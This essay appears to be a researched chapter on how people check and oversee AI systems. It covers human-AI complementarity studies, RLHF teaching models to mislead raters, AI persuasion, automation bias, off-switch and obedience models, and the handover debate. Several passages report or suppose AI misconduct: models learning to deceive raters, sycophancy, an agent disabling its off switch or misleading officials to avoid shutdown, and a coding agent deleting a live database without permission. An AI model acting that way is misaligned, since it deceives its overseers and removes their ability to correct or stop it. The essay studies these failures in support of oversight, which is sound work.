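Another way to narrow the gap is to teach the person checking the plan. AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself and surpassed every human player. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested how much of its knowledge people could learn.

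The researchers searched AlphaZero's neural network for concepts, which they defined as directions in the network's internal activity that separate the lines of play it chooses from those it rejects. They kept only concepts that were both new and teachable. A concept counted as new if AlphaZero's games reflected it better than human games did. To test whether it was teachable, they trained a weaker version of the network on example positions and checked whether that version began to choose the right moves in others.

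Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts. Next they saw AlphaZero's choices and calculations for these positions. Finally they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts, and all four found AlphaZero's moves more often than before. Some of the moves sacrificed material or went against familiar principles in return for an advantage much later in the game.

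The size of the improvement is uncertain because the experiment had only four players and a limited number of positions, and part of the improvement may come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The teachability test also removed whatever a weaker network could not learn, so the experiment can't measure how much of AlphaZero's play is beyond people. But it does show that some of AlphaZero's strategy, like the idea behind Move 37, is made up of patterns a very good player can learn from examples. The grandmasters are among the strongest chess players alive, and AlphaZero had no incentive to mislead them. A dispatcher learning from her router would start with much less knowledge, and the owner would have to pay for her lessons.

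## How well people perform as checkers

Psychologists were comparing expert judgement with simple rules long before there were AI systems to supervise. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas made the same predictions about people, and the formulas usually did at least as well. Later reviewers counted 136 such studies, and according to Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the clinicians were more accurate in no more than 5 per cent of them. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) put the formulas' average advantage at about 10 per cent.

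Experts lose to formulas partly because they combine information inconsistently. Suppose a dispatcher predicts late deliveries from distance, traffic and weather. She gives each factor the right weight on average, but gives traffic too much on days when she has just sat in a jam. A formula with her average weights would predict better than she does. She still has the advantage when something happens that the formula leaves out, such as a bridge closing that morning.

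### When people and machines decide together

It seems sensible to show experts the machine's answer and let them overrule it when they know better. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

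| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better partner alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were the better partner | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was the better partner | −0.54 |

The teams beat people working alone, but on average did worse than the better of the two partners working alone. One set of experiments included two tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the team 69 per cent. At identifying birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, people 81 per cent and the team 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are poor at a task are also poor at noticing when the AI is wrong. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Showing people the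 AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

The loss is not inevitable. Recchia and colleagues note that the review found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. Most of the experiments also gave participants few chances to learn, such as being told afterwards whether they had been right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same studies and found that explanations were associated with gains when participants got such feedback and with losses when they didn't. This evidence is tentative, because the reanalysis compares different experiments instead of varying the feedback within one. If it holds up, the dispatcher can become a better judge of her router, because she learns by evening how the routes went. The owner can't improve in the same way at judging ten-year leases, because their results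 take years to appear.

### Where people's mistakes differ from the machine's

Someone who lowers a team's average score can still be valuable if she catches mistakes that the machine can't. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reports the largest set of measurements of this so far on tasks related to AI safety. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from 416 paid raters, who decided, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or whether an agent's behaviour was suspicious. For each item, the most common answer among three raters counted as the human answer. The table compares these answers with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

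| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Someone who always knew which side to believe would be right whenever either side was, or 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0 per cent of the time, well above the accuracy of either side on its own.

People and the AI were both wrong on 22 per cent of the items. If they made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong on 13 per cent (0.375 × 0.347), and perfect selection between their answers would reach 87 per cent accuracy. People and the AI therefore tend to find the same items hard. A second AI is an even less independent checker. On the items the researchers held back for testing, perfect selection between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash would reach 74.9 per cent, compared with 78.1 to 79.1 per cent for either model paired with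 people.

People and Sonnet tended to make different mistakes. On household tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. People also wrongly refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted. When judging reports by an AI trading agent that had received insider tips, Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest ones deceptive where people did not, but it caught four deceptive reports that people missed.

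Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which both sides would make mistakes. They wanted a screening model to score below 70 per cent, and rejected tasks that models already did too well, such as finding hidden backdoors in code, where the score was 95.8 per cent. The 12.7 per cent is therefore an estimate for tasks that are hard for current models, and is weak evidence of how often people would correct an AI in ordinary use. It also depends on having three raters. On questions about cultural knowledge, single raters were right 60 per cent of the time and groups of three 71 per cent.

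### What happened when AI helped the checkers

Other raters judged the same items with one of two kinds of help. In the first, Sonnet gave up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short argument and none marked as preferred. In the second, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The table covers only the first kind of help, and its last three rows include figures calculated from the published ones.

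| | Without help | With suggested answers |
|---|---|---|
| People right, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| People right where Sonnet was right | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| People right where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Attainable by perfect selection | 78.0% | 72.4% |

People with suggestions corrected far fewer of Sonnet's mistakes, although the help appears to have made almost no difference in the first row. Correcting those mistakes is the reason for having a human checker. The correction rate fell similarly with Gemini's help, from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent, although overall accuracy rose to 64.5 per cent.

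In one example, a user asked an AI assistant which statistic about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend", and the assistant chose the one for men. When then asked about the user's gender, it said it had no information. All three unassisted raters recognised that the second answer was deceptive. Sonnet suggested both readings but judged the reply truthful, and two of the three raters who saw its arguments agreed. In the dataset this example came from, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another of its suggestions was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time.

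These results don't prove that the help caused the change. The researchers recruited people for the conditions in separate rounds, and it's unclear from their records whether they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in skill, care or use of the internet. Only 11 people judged all the household-robot items without help, compared with 43 in the subtask condition, so a few careful individuals could have raised the unassisted score.

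Such comparisons easily go wrong, and the researchers found and corrected two errors in theirs. One dataset at first had about seven unassisted raters per question and three assisted ones. Larger groups vote more accurately, so the help looked harmful. On another dataset, the software discarded 25.8 per cent of the unassisted answers because of their formatting but almost none from the subtask condition, which made the subtasks look helpful.

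Still, less able raters would have done worse on every kind of item. The assisted groups did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, as one would expect if they were following it. They might also have been more inclined to defer from the start, and only random assignment could rule that out.

The researchers also found no good substitute for the perfect selector. The simplest one they tried compared the three raters' answers with five from the AI and chose the side whose answers agreed more. It scored 67.9 per cent on the test items, against 67.0 per cent for Sonnet alone and a possible 79.1 with perfect selection. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, even the best selector, chosen with hindsight, averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. Confidence is a poor guide because a model can make the same mistake every time. On unsafe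 household tasks, 39 correct human refusals were overruled because Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times.

### Training on human approval

Checkers' mistakes can also affect the next version of the machine, because developers train models on human ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes a model better or only more convincing. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages, using two reward models, and to write programs that passed two simple tests. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

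| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings from the same task | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed. After training, the reading model invented more believable statistics and stopped contradicting itself. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests the judges thought of. The judges spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests than before, but made more mistakes.

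This was once the standard demonstration of the problem, but it is now much less convincing. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the reading questions were unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passages. Training could therefore neither teach the model to be right nor reward it for being right, so the model could learn only to be persuasive. The researchers repeated one of the three experiments with complete passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell.

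Chandna and his co-authors did not repeat the human judgements or fix the other two experiments, and they accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their result suggests that the incentive matters much less when the reward depends on information that can separate right answers from wrong ones. This is somewhat reassuring where a rater can read the passage or run the program, but less so for plans that people can't check, because the faulty experiment accidentally reproduced that situation. Even there the effect was fragile. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall.

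*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmer models are also more sycophantic, meaning they are more likely to agree with users who are wrong. A rater who prefers friendly answers may therefore reward less accurate ones.

### Persuasion at machine speed

A machine can also influence its checker by arguing for its own plan. Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence helps much with persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this with 18,978 text conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three of their four experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or human persuader, typically for about 15 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much each persuader changed these ratings compared with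 a chat on a neutral subject.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 points |
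| AI without limits | about 13.9 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics, done hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a similar pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of accurate claims did. People could also barely tell which persuaders were telling them falsehoods. The correlation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and people's sense that the persuader had made things up was only 0.05.

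In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

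A shift in opinion that fades in months can still last long enough for someone to sign a lease. But these people were giving opinions on policy, not checking plans against facts, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. The result for the slowed-down AI suggests limiting how much and how fast a machine may write to its checker. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether this would help people judge plans.

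### Automation bias and the loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, even without an argument for it, and overlook evidence against it. In one of their studies, Recchia and colleagues showed people long answers from GPT-4, told them the model was usually but not always right, and let them do research online. The participants became more confident in the answers, even when they were wrong. Someone who starts from the machine's conclusion may look mainly for facts that support it.

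In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower problem, which she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is happening, yet she has to take over when something goes wrong. Suppose the dispatcher approves one route a day and one route in a thousand is dangerous. On average she will wait almost three years for a dangerous one. If she stops reading the routes in the first month, she will usually see no harm from it for a long time. By the time a dangerous route comes, she may have forgotten how to plan a better one.

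In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued that AI agents make this worse. An agent produces plans, commands and reports faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. Users get tired of the requests and approve them without looking closely. Since the agent does the work, users also lose the skill needed to spot a mistake. If developers treat the approvals as evidence of good work and train on them, the next agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that get approved even faster.

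The evidence for these steps is uneven. Decades of research in aviation and other fields have documented automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on early studies and users' own accounts for their evidence of fatigue among people who supervise coding agents. Some of their evidence on lost skills comes from related activities such as essay writing, where an experiment found weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model. They present the last step, in which careless approvals enter training, as a potential feedback loop.

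Some people have become more skilled by working with stronger machines. Go players have improved since AlphaGo, and chess grandmasters learned new ideas from AlphaZero. But these players still choose their own moves when they play. A dispatcher who only presses "approve" doesn't get that practice, so her skill may depend less on how good the machine is than on whether she still plans some routes herself.

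Mitchell and her co-authors consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and the user has to follow a long plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt before agents change again.

### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies, some for developers and some for the organisations that use agents.

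- **Friction:** the checker writes down her own view before she sees the agent's, or has to answer a question such as what evidence would change her mind.
- **Fewer, better decisions:** the agent works within fixed limits and presents related actions together, software checks whatever needs no judgement, and the person decides the rest.
- **Tests of attention:** supervisors plant known errors, called canaries, and watch for approvals that get faster while the work gets harder.
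- **Practice and rest:** checkers regularly do the task without AI, take breaks and rotate between jobs.
- **Incentives:** nobody checks work that she benefits from approving, and nobody has a target for how much to approve.

The evidence is strongest for controlling what the checker sees and when. Shi and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which making people think before they accepted advice reduced their reliance on wrong advice. They also cite a 2026 fact-checking study in which raters were better at judging when to trust the AI if they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. However, users may dislike such systems, so a company that sells agents has a reason to leave these measures out.

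Extra time alone does not seem to help much. In the study by Shi and her colleagues, spending much more time did not reliably make raters more accurate. The people who judged the programs in Wen's experiment and those who researched GPT-4's answers online also worked hard but still accepted mistakes. They lacked a source of information independent enough to contradict the machine.

An owner can plant errors to find out whether a checker has stopped paying attention, but it is harder to establish that she is reliable. A dispatcher who notices only half of all bad routes has about a one in a million chance of catching 20 planted ones in a row, so the owner would almost certainly find out. To be 95 per cent confident that she misses fewer than one in 100, the owner would have to plant about 300 and see her catch every one. The planted errors would also have to resemble the real ones, which is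 difficult when the worst mistakes are of a kind that nobody has thought of. Monitoring has two other drawbacks. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and employees who know that the firm times their reviews can leave the page open without reading it.

The evidence for several of the other remedies comes mainly from fields such as aviation, medicine and office work. Mitchell and her co-authors mark two of their monitoring ideas as new proposals. One tracks whether checkers still ask for more information when the stakes rise, and the other whether an agent's style changes as its overseer tires. They recommend combining several remedies, on the grounds that breaks, rotation and planted errors still work when the checker's judgement in the moment fails.

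### A weak checker of a stronger machine

In the complementarity study, people made more mistakes than the AI. They rejected 23.7 per cent of its correct answers, and nobody found a reliable way to tell when to believe them. But they were right about 36.7 per cent of the items that the AI got wrong. How much those corrections help depends on how accurate the AI is. The table assumes that people catch mistakes and reject correct answers at the same rates as in the study.

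| AI accuracy | People right, AI wrong | AI right, people wrong | False alarms per correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65.3% | 12.7% | 15.5% | 1.2 |
| 80% | 7.3% | 19.0% | 2.6 |
| 95% | 1.8% | 22.5% | 12 |
| 99% | 0.4% | 23.5% | 64 |

The people in the bottom row are as skilled as those in the top row, but almost all their objections are mistaken. A manager who looked only at those objections would learn to ignore them, and a sensible checker would start to doubt herself. This may be one reason teams did worse in Vaccaro's review when the AI was the stronger partner. The real numbers could be better or worse than the table's, because the mistakes a very accurate AI still makes may be obvious ones, like KataGo's failure to defend its ring, or may be harder for people to notice.

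Sixty-four false alarms are too many if a false alarm is as bad as a missed error, but not if a missed error means a fatal accident and a false alarm means a ten-minute delay. When one mistake is worse than the other, one can also use human judgement without knowing whether the human or the AI is right. Suppose the household robot acts only when both Sonnet and the human raters approve. On the tasks with clearly specified actions, this rule would have stopped 48 unsafe actions that Sonnet alone would have allowed, but also 15 safe ones. With Gemini in place of Sonnet, it would have stopped 20 unsafe actions and 14 safe ones. These figures come from raters who had not seen the AI's advice. On detailed unsafe plans, such raters were right 89.7 per cent of the time, compared with 81.2 per cent for those who had seen Sonnet's suggestions.

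## When human judgement should overrule the machine

If a household robot needs a person's approval to act, she will sometimes veto an action that the robot was right to propose. One reason to give her a veto anyway is that she may know something the robot doesn't, especially about what she wants. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine that calculates expected benefits has a reason to defer, which means leaving the decision to a person even where its own estimate differs.

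### The off-switch game

The game has one machine and one person. The machine has a plan that is worth U to her. U is positive if the plan would leave her better off and negative if it would leave her worse off, and switching the machine off is worth 0. The machine tries to do as well as possible for her, but it isn't sure what U is. It has three options:

- It can carry out the plan without asking, for example by disabling its off switch. This is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the machine considers possible.
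- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the plan and wait for her to allow it or press the switch.

A perfect judge allows every plan with a positive U and stops every plan with a negative one. Waiting for her is then worth the average of max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

So the machine can't lose by asking a perfect judge, and it gains whenever it thinks the plan could turn out either way.

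Suppose the delivery firm's agent considers leaving parcels with neighbours when customers are out. Customers will either like this, which is worth +10 to the owner, or hate it, which is worth −10. The agent puts the chance of −10 at 40 per cent. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, while asking an owner who is always right is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she decides wrongly 20 per cent of the time, asking is worth 4. In general, if p is the chance of −10 (and is below one half) and e is her error rate,

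value of asking − value of going ahead = 10 × (p − e)

| Agent's estimate of the chance of −10 | Going ahead | Asking a perfect judge | Asking a judge who errs 20% of the time | Asking pays if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 20% | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20% |
| 5% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 5% |
| 1% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 1% |

When the stakes are equal, the agent should defer only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than the agent's own best guess. The surer the agent is, the weaker its reason to defer. If its best guess has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the owner has to be right more than 95 per cent of the time, which is far better than people managed in the experiments on checking AI. Asking also takes time. In this case even a perfect judge adds only half a point, so the agent has no reason to ask if the delay loses more than that.

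Unequal stakes strengthen the case for asking the owner. If the bad outcome means a loss of 100 instead of 10, and its chance is still 5 per cent, going ahead without asking has an expected value of 4.5. Asking her is then better as long as she errs less than about 34 per cent of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derived a formula for the case in which the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

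gain from deferring = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here c is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess, and s measures how much more likely she is to allow a plan as its worth rises. The first term is what the machine gains because she tends to stop bad plans. The second is what it would lose if the off switch were pressed at random as often as she presses it. If her decisions have nothing to do with the plan's worth, s is zero and the machine has no reason to ask her. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool.

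The model of human error behind these results is optimistic because it assumes that people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. Under this assumption, someone who lets through a plan worth −10 about 12 per cent of the time would let through one worth −50 only once in 22,000 times. In practice, a plan can be very harmful precisely because nobody recognises the harm.

The machine must also treat the person's decision as evidence about U. If it models her as a random event, waiting never beats the better of the other two options. Her decision must be its only source of that evidence. An agent that could learn the same thing from customers' emails might disable the switch, read the emails and then decide for itself.

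Later versions of the game reach similar conclusions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that, when the human is only partly rational, the machine will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty alone is not enough. But designers can't just make a machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine that knew nothing about what the human wanted could not pick out a plan worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that the more options a machine has, the more value it loses when designers strengthen its incentive to ask.

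### Obedience and performance

The owner may also give orders that don't serve her own aims. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives a series of orders, infers from them what the person values, and decides whether to obey each one. In their model, an action's value is a weighted sum of its features, such as driving time and distance. Only the person knows the weights, but she sometimes orders the wrong action.

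Milli and colleagues proved that a robot acting on its best estimate of the weights does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys, and strictly better if the person ever makes a mistake. As this robot learns, it comes to follow her orders only when they are the best choice. A robot that always obeys can never outperform the person who commands it, so obedience limits how well it can do, and the loss is greater when she makes more mistakes.

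The proof assumes that the robot's list of features includes everything the human cares about. Suppose the router's list includes time and distance but not schools. The back lane takes 88 minutes, while the northern route takes 100 minutes and covers more distance. The dispatcher orders the northern route because the back lane passes the school gate. No weighting of time and distance can justify her order, because the northern route is worse on both. The router therefore treats the order as a mistake and takes the back lane, even though she is acting on information it lacks.

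In simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more, and still did better than robots that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. They also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while checking whether each one fits its model. If the orders often don't fit, the model is probably missing something and the robot should go on obeying. In the simulations, a trial of ten orders was enough to help. But the test would miss a consideration that rarely comes up, such as a school that matters to the dispatcher only on the first day of term.

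### Machines that are sure and wrong

An error that makes a plan look better than it is can also stop the machine from asking its owner about it. Suppose the machine puts the chance that customers will hate its plan at 5 per cent when it is really 30 per cent, and the owner errs 10 per cent of the time. The machine calculates that going ahead is worth 9 and asking is worth 8.5, so it goes ahead. The true values are 4 and 6, so it should have asked. A strong search makes this mistake more likely, because it tends to pick plans that the machine has overestimated.

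One response is to design the machine to accept shutdown however sure it is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires of such a design that people can safely turn the machine off, that the machine neither blocks the switch nor tries to cause its own shutdown, and that it otherwise does its job well. These requirements are hard to meet together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that an earlier attempt, which adjusted the machine's utility function, could at best make it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Another proposal gives the machine incomplete preferences, so that it has no preference between some outcomes and no reason to give anything up to swap one for another. *The Veto Variable* argues that capable agents will want to weaken human vetoes, but acknowledges that this argument does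 not cover such a machine.

That argument applies to machines that treat their goal as settled and see no benefit in correction. According to *The Veto Variable*, even a correctly specified, benevolent goal would not protect the veto. A machine that maximises total human welfare has no reason to kill anyone, but it may have a reason to mislead the few people who can stop it. Suppose ten officials can switch off a system that serves eight billion people. If misleading them harms only those ten, the loss in total welfare is at most that of ten people, about one part in 800 million. Misleading them would serve the machine's goal if avoiding their interference raised total welfare by more than that.

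The calculation assumes that welfare adds up across people and that nobody else suffers from the deception. The second assumption would be false if the officials had been about to prevent a disaster. Researchers also disagree about whether trained models have settled goals at all. Still, the example is a reason to keep the ability to stop a machine even when its intentions are good.

### Reasons for a veto besides accuracy

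If accuracy were the only reason for a human veto, people would have to give up the veto over each kind of decision as machines became more reliable at it. But there are other reasons for a veto, and some of them would remain.

A wrong veto often costs only a delay, whereas nobody can undo some wrong actions. This favours checking immediately before irreversible steps. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, cite a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database without permission during a freeze on changes. They also calculate how far apart routine checks can be. If each step is correct with probability p, given that all earlier steps were, and people want a run of steps to be free of errors with probability at least τ, the longest run between checks is

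L = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

If each step is 95 per cent reliable and the whole task must have at least a one-half chance of success, L, the maximum number of steps, is 13. The argument from irreversible harm has limits, because waiting can also do permanent damage. For example, a system that defends a network against an attack lasting seconds can't wait for someone to read its proposal.

Machines' errors also tend to coincide. Suppose each of a thousand delivery firms has a 1 per cent chance of a complete routing failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten firms fail in a typical year and the rest can carry their parcels. If all the firms use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the average is still ten failures a year, but all thousand firms fail together once a century on average. A human veto can prevent such a collapse even if people are less accurate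 than the model, provided they don't all make the same mistake. People who have just read the model's arguments for its plan are less likely to prevent it.

Adding more machine checkers may not help. Li and colleagues show that if two runs leave identical records, but the system kept to its goal in only one of them, no monitor that reads only the record can judge both correctly. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't remove this limit. For example, a reference to an invented paper can look just like a reference to a real one, and only a search of the literature can tell them apart. A person who reads only the record has the same limit, so this is an argument for outside information, not for human checkers in particular. Li and colleagues accept that machines can do much of the checking once people have validated the method.

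They hold that people are indispensable for a different job, authorising and revising the goal. The off-switch game treats U as a fact the owner knows and the machine is trying to discover. But when the owner considers a second depot, she may not yet know whether she wants a bigger firm or one where she knows every driver by name. She has to make up her mind, and a machine that correctly predicts her choice hasn't made it for her. Similarly, a patient may refuse an operation that would lengthen her life, and her surgeon has no right to perform it just because he is correct about the operation.

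The right to choose ends is weaker when other people bear the consequences. The owner can decide how large her firm should be, but the parents at the school also have a claim to a say in where her van goes. A decision that affects everyone should be judged by whether they had a fair part in making it. Voters put up with governments they dislike partly because they had a vote and will have another. They would lose that reason if a machine chose the ministers, even if it chose more competent ones.

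Legitimacy also requires someone to answer for the result. An Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal rejected this. An institution that must answer for a machine's decisions needs the power to stop them, and the information and time to use that power.

### Rules on long-term planners and human oversight

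In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues doubt that people could rely on a veto over sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, which are designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long horizon. Such an agent may have a reason to keep people from interfering with its reward. Testing it would be dangerous if it had a real opportunity to escape control, but if it could tell that it had no such opportunity, its good behaviour would reveal little about what it would do elsewhere. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments ban developers from building such agents and tightly control the resources needed to build them.

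The proposal targets the combination of traits that makes instrumental goals most worrying, and it would not restrict translation programs or routers. The line would be hard to draw, because regulators would have to decide how capable is too capable without running the dangerous test, and METR's time horizons do not measure how far ahead an agent plans.

The European Union's AI Act takes the opposite approach for many present uses, allowing the system but requiring people to oversee it. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Li and colleagues note that the oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring. Ordinary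 route-planning software would not count, but software that assigned rounds to drivers based on their behaviour would.

The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Ben Green (2022) made the main objection to rules of this type in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and argued that people can't do what most of them require. Human oversight then makes matters worse in one respect, because it lets an agency adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that someone is watching it, and that person takes the blame when the algorithm fails. Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all,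 then show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

The evidence on automation bias supports Green's first point. Article 14 acknowledges the bias, but being aware of a bias doesn't cure it. Green's remedy still allows a human veto, but moves part of it from the clerk who has ten minutes for each case to the public body that decides whether to install the system. That body has more time and can reject the system entirely.

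### The dispute over handover

In the autumn of 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about a much larger transfer of decisions. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes "handover" as an arrangement in which humanity survives in comfort but a godlike AI directs its future. She quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who says that if people built such an AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was aligned, and when most of humanity would have consented. Even a perfect test of its alignment would not show that people had consented.

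Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation of handover the industry's "silent consensus". He told a Harvard audience in October that people in the industry don't necessarily think handover is good but "share the intuition that it is inevitable", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball urged his listeners to reject this consensus.

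In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by the news site Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical and safety-critical cases. But he had also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

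Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that he believes AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that gains in efficiency or security never justify giving up self-determination. He compared the question to the old argument about autocracy, which would be wrong even if it made decisions faster. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

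The reasons for a veto support this distinction, since they are weak for driving and strong for government. Nearly everyone in a car wants to arrive alive, accident statistics can show whether people or machines drive better, and most single mistakes harm few people. If the machine makes far fewer mistakes, a person who keeps grabbing the wheel does more harm than good. Every car could still share the same fault, which is a reason to keep a way of stopping the fleet. In government, people disagree about the aims, results take years to appear, and some mistakes are permanent.

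The distinction is less helpful for cases in between. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. A machine could complete this task from beginning to end, and it is also much of what governments do. AI research is another difficult case. Amodei wants people to supervise AI systems that build their successors, because capabilities could otherwise advance faster than people can control. Meanwhile, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

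Some critics doubt Amodei's denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The Straits Times notes that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the reply consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements.

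Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" in November. In OpenAI's essay of 30 November, he and Greg Brockman wrote that AI should ensure that people remain in control of the future. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control. They add that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. This implies that a company could give a machine the right objective and still have a reason to limit how capable the machine becomes.

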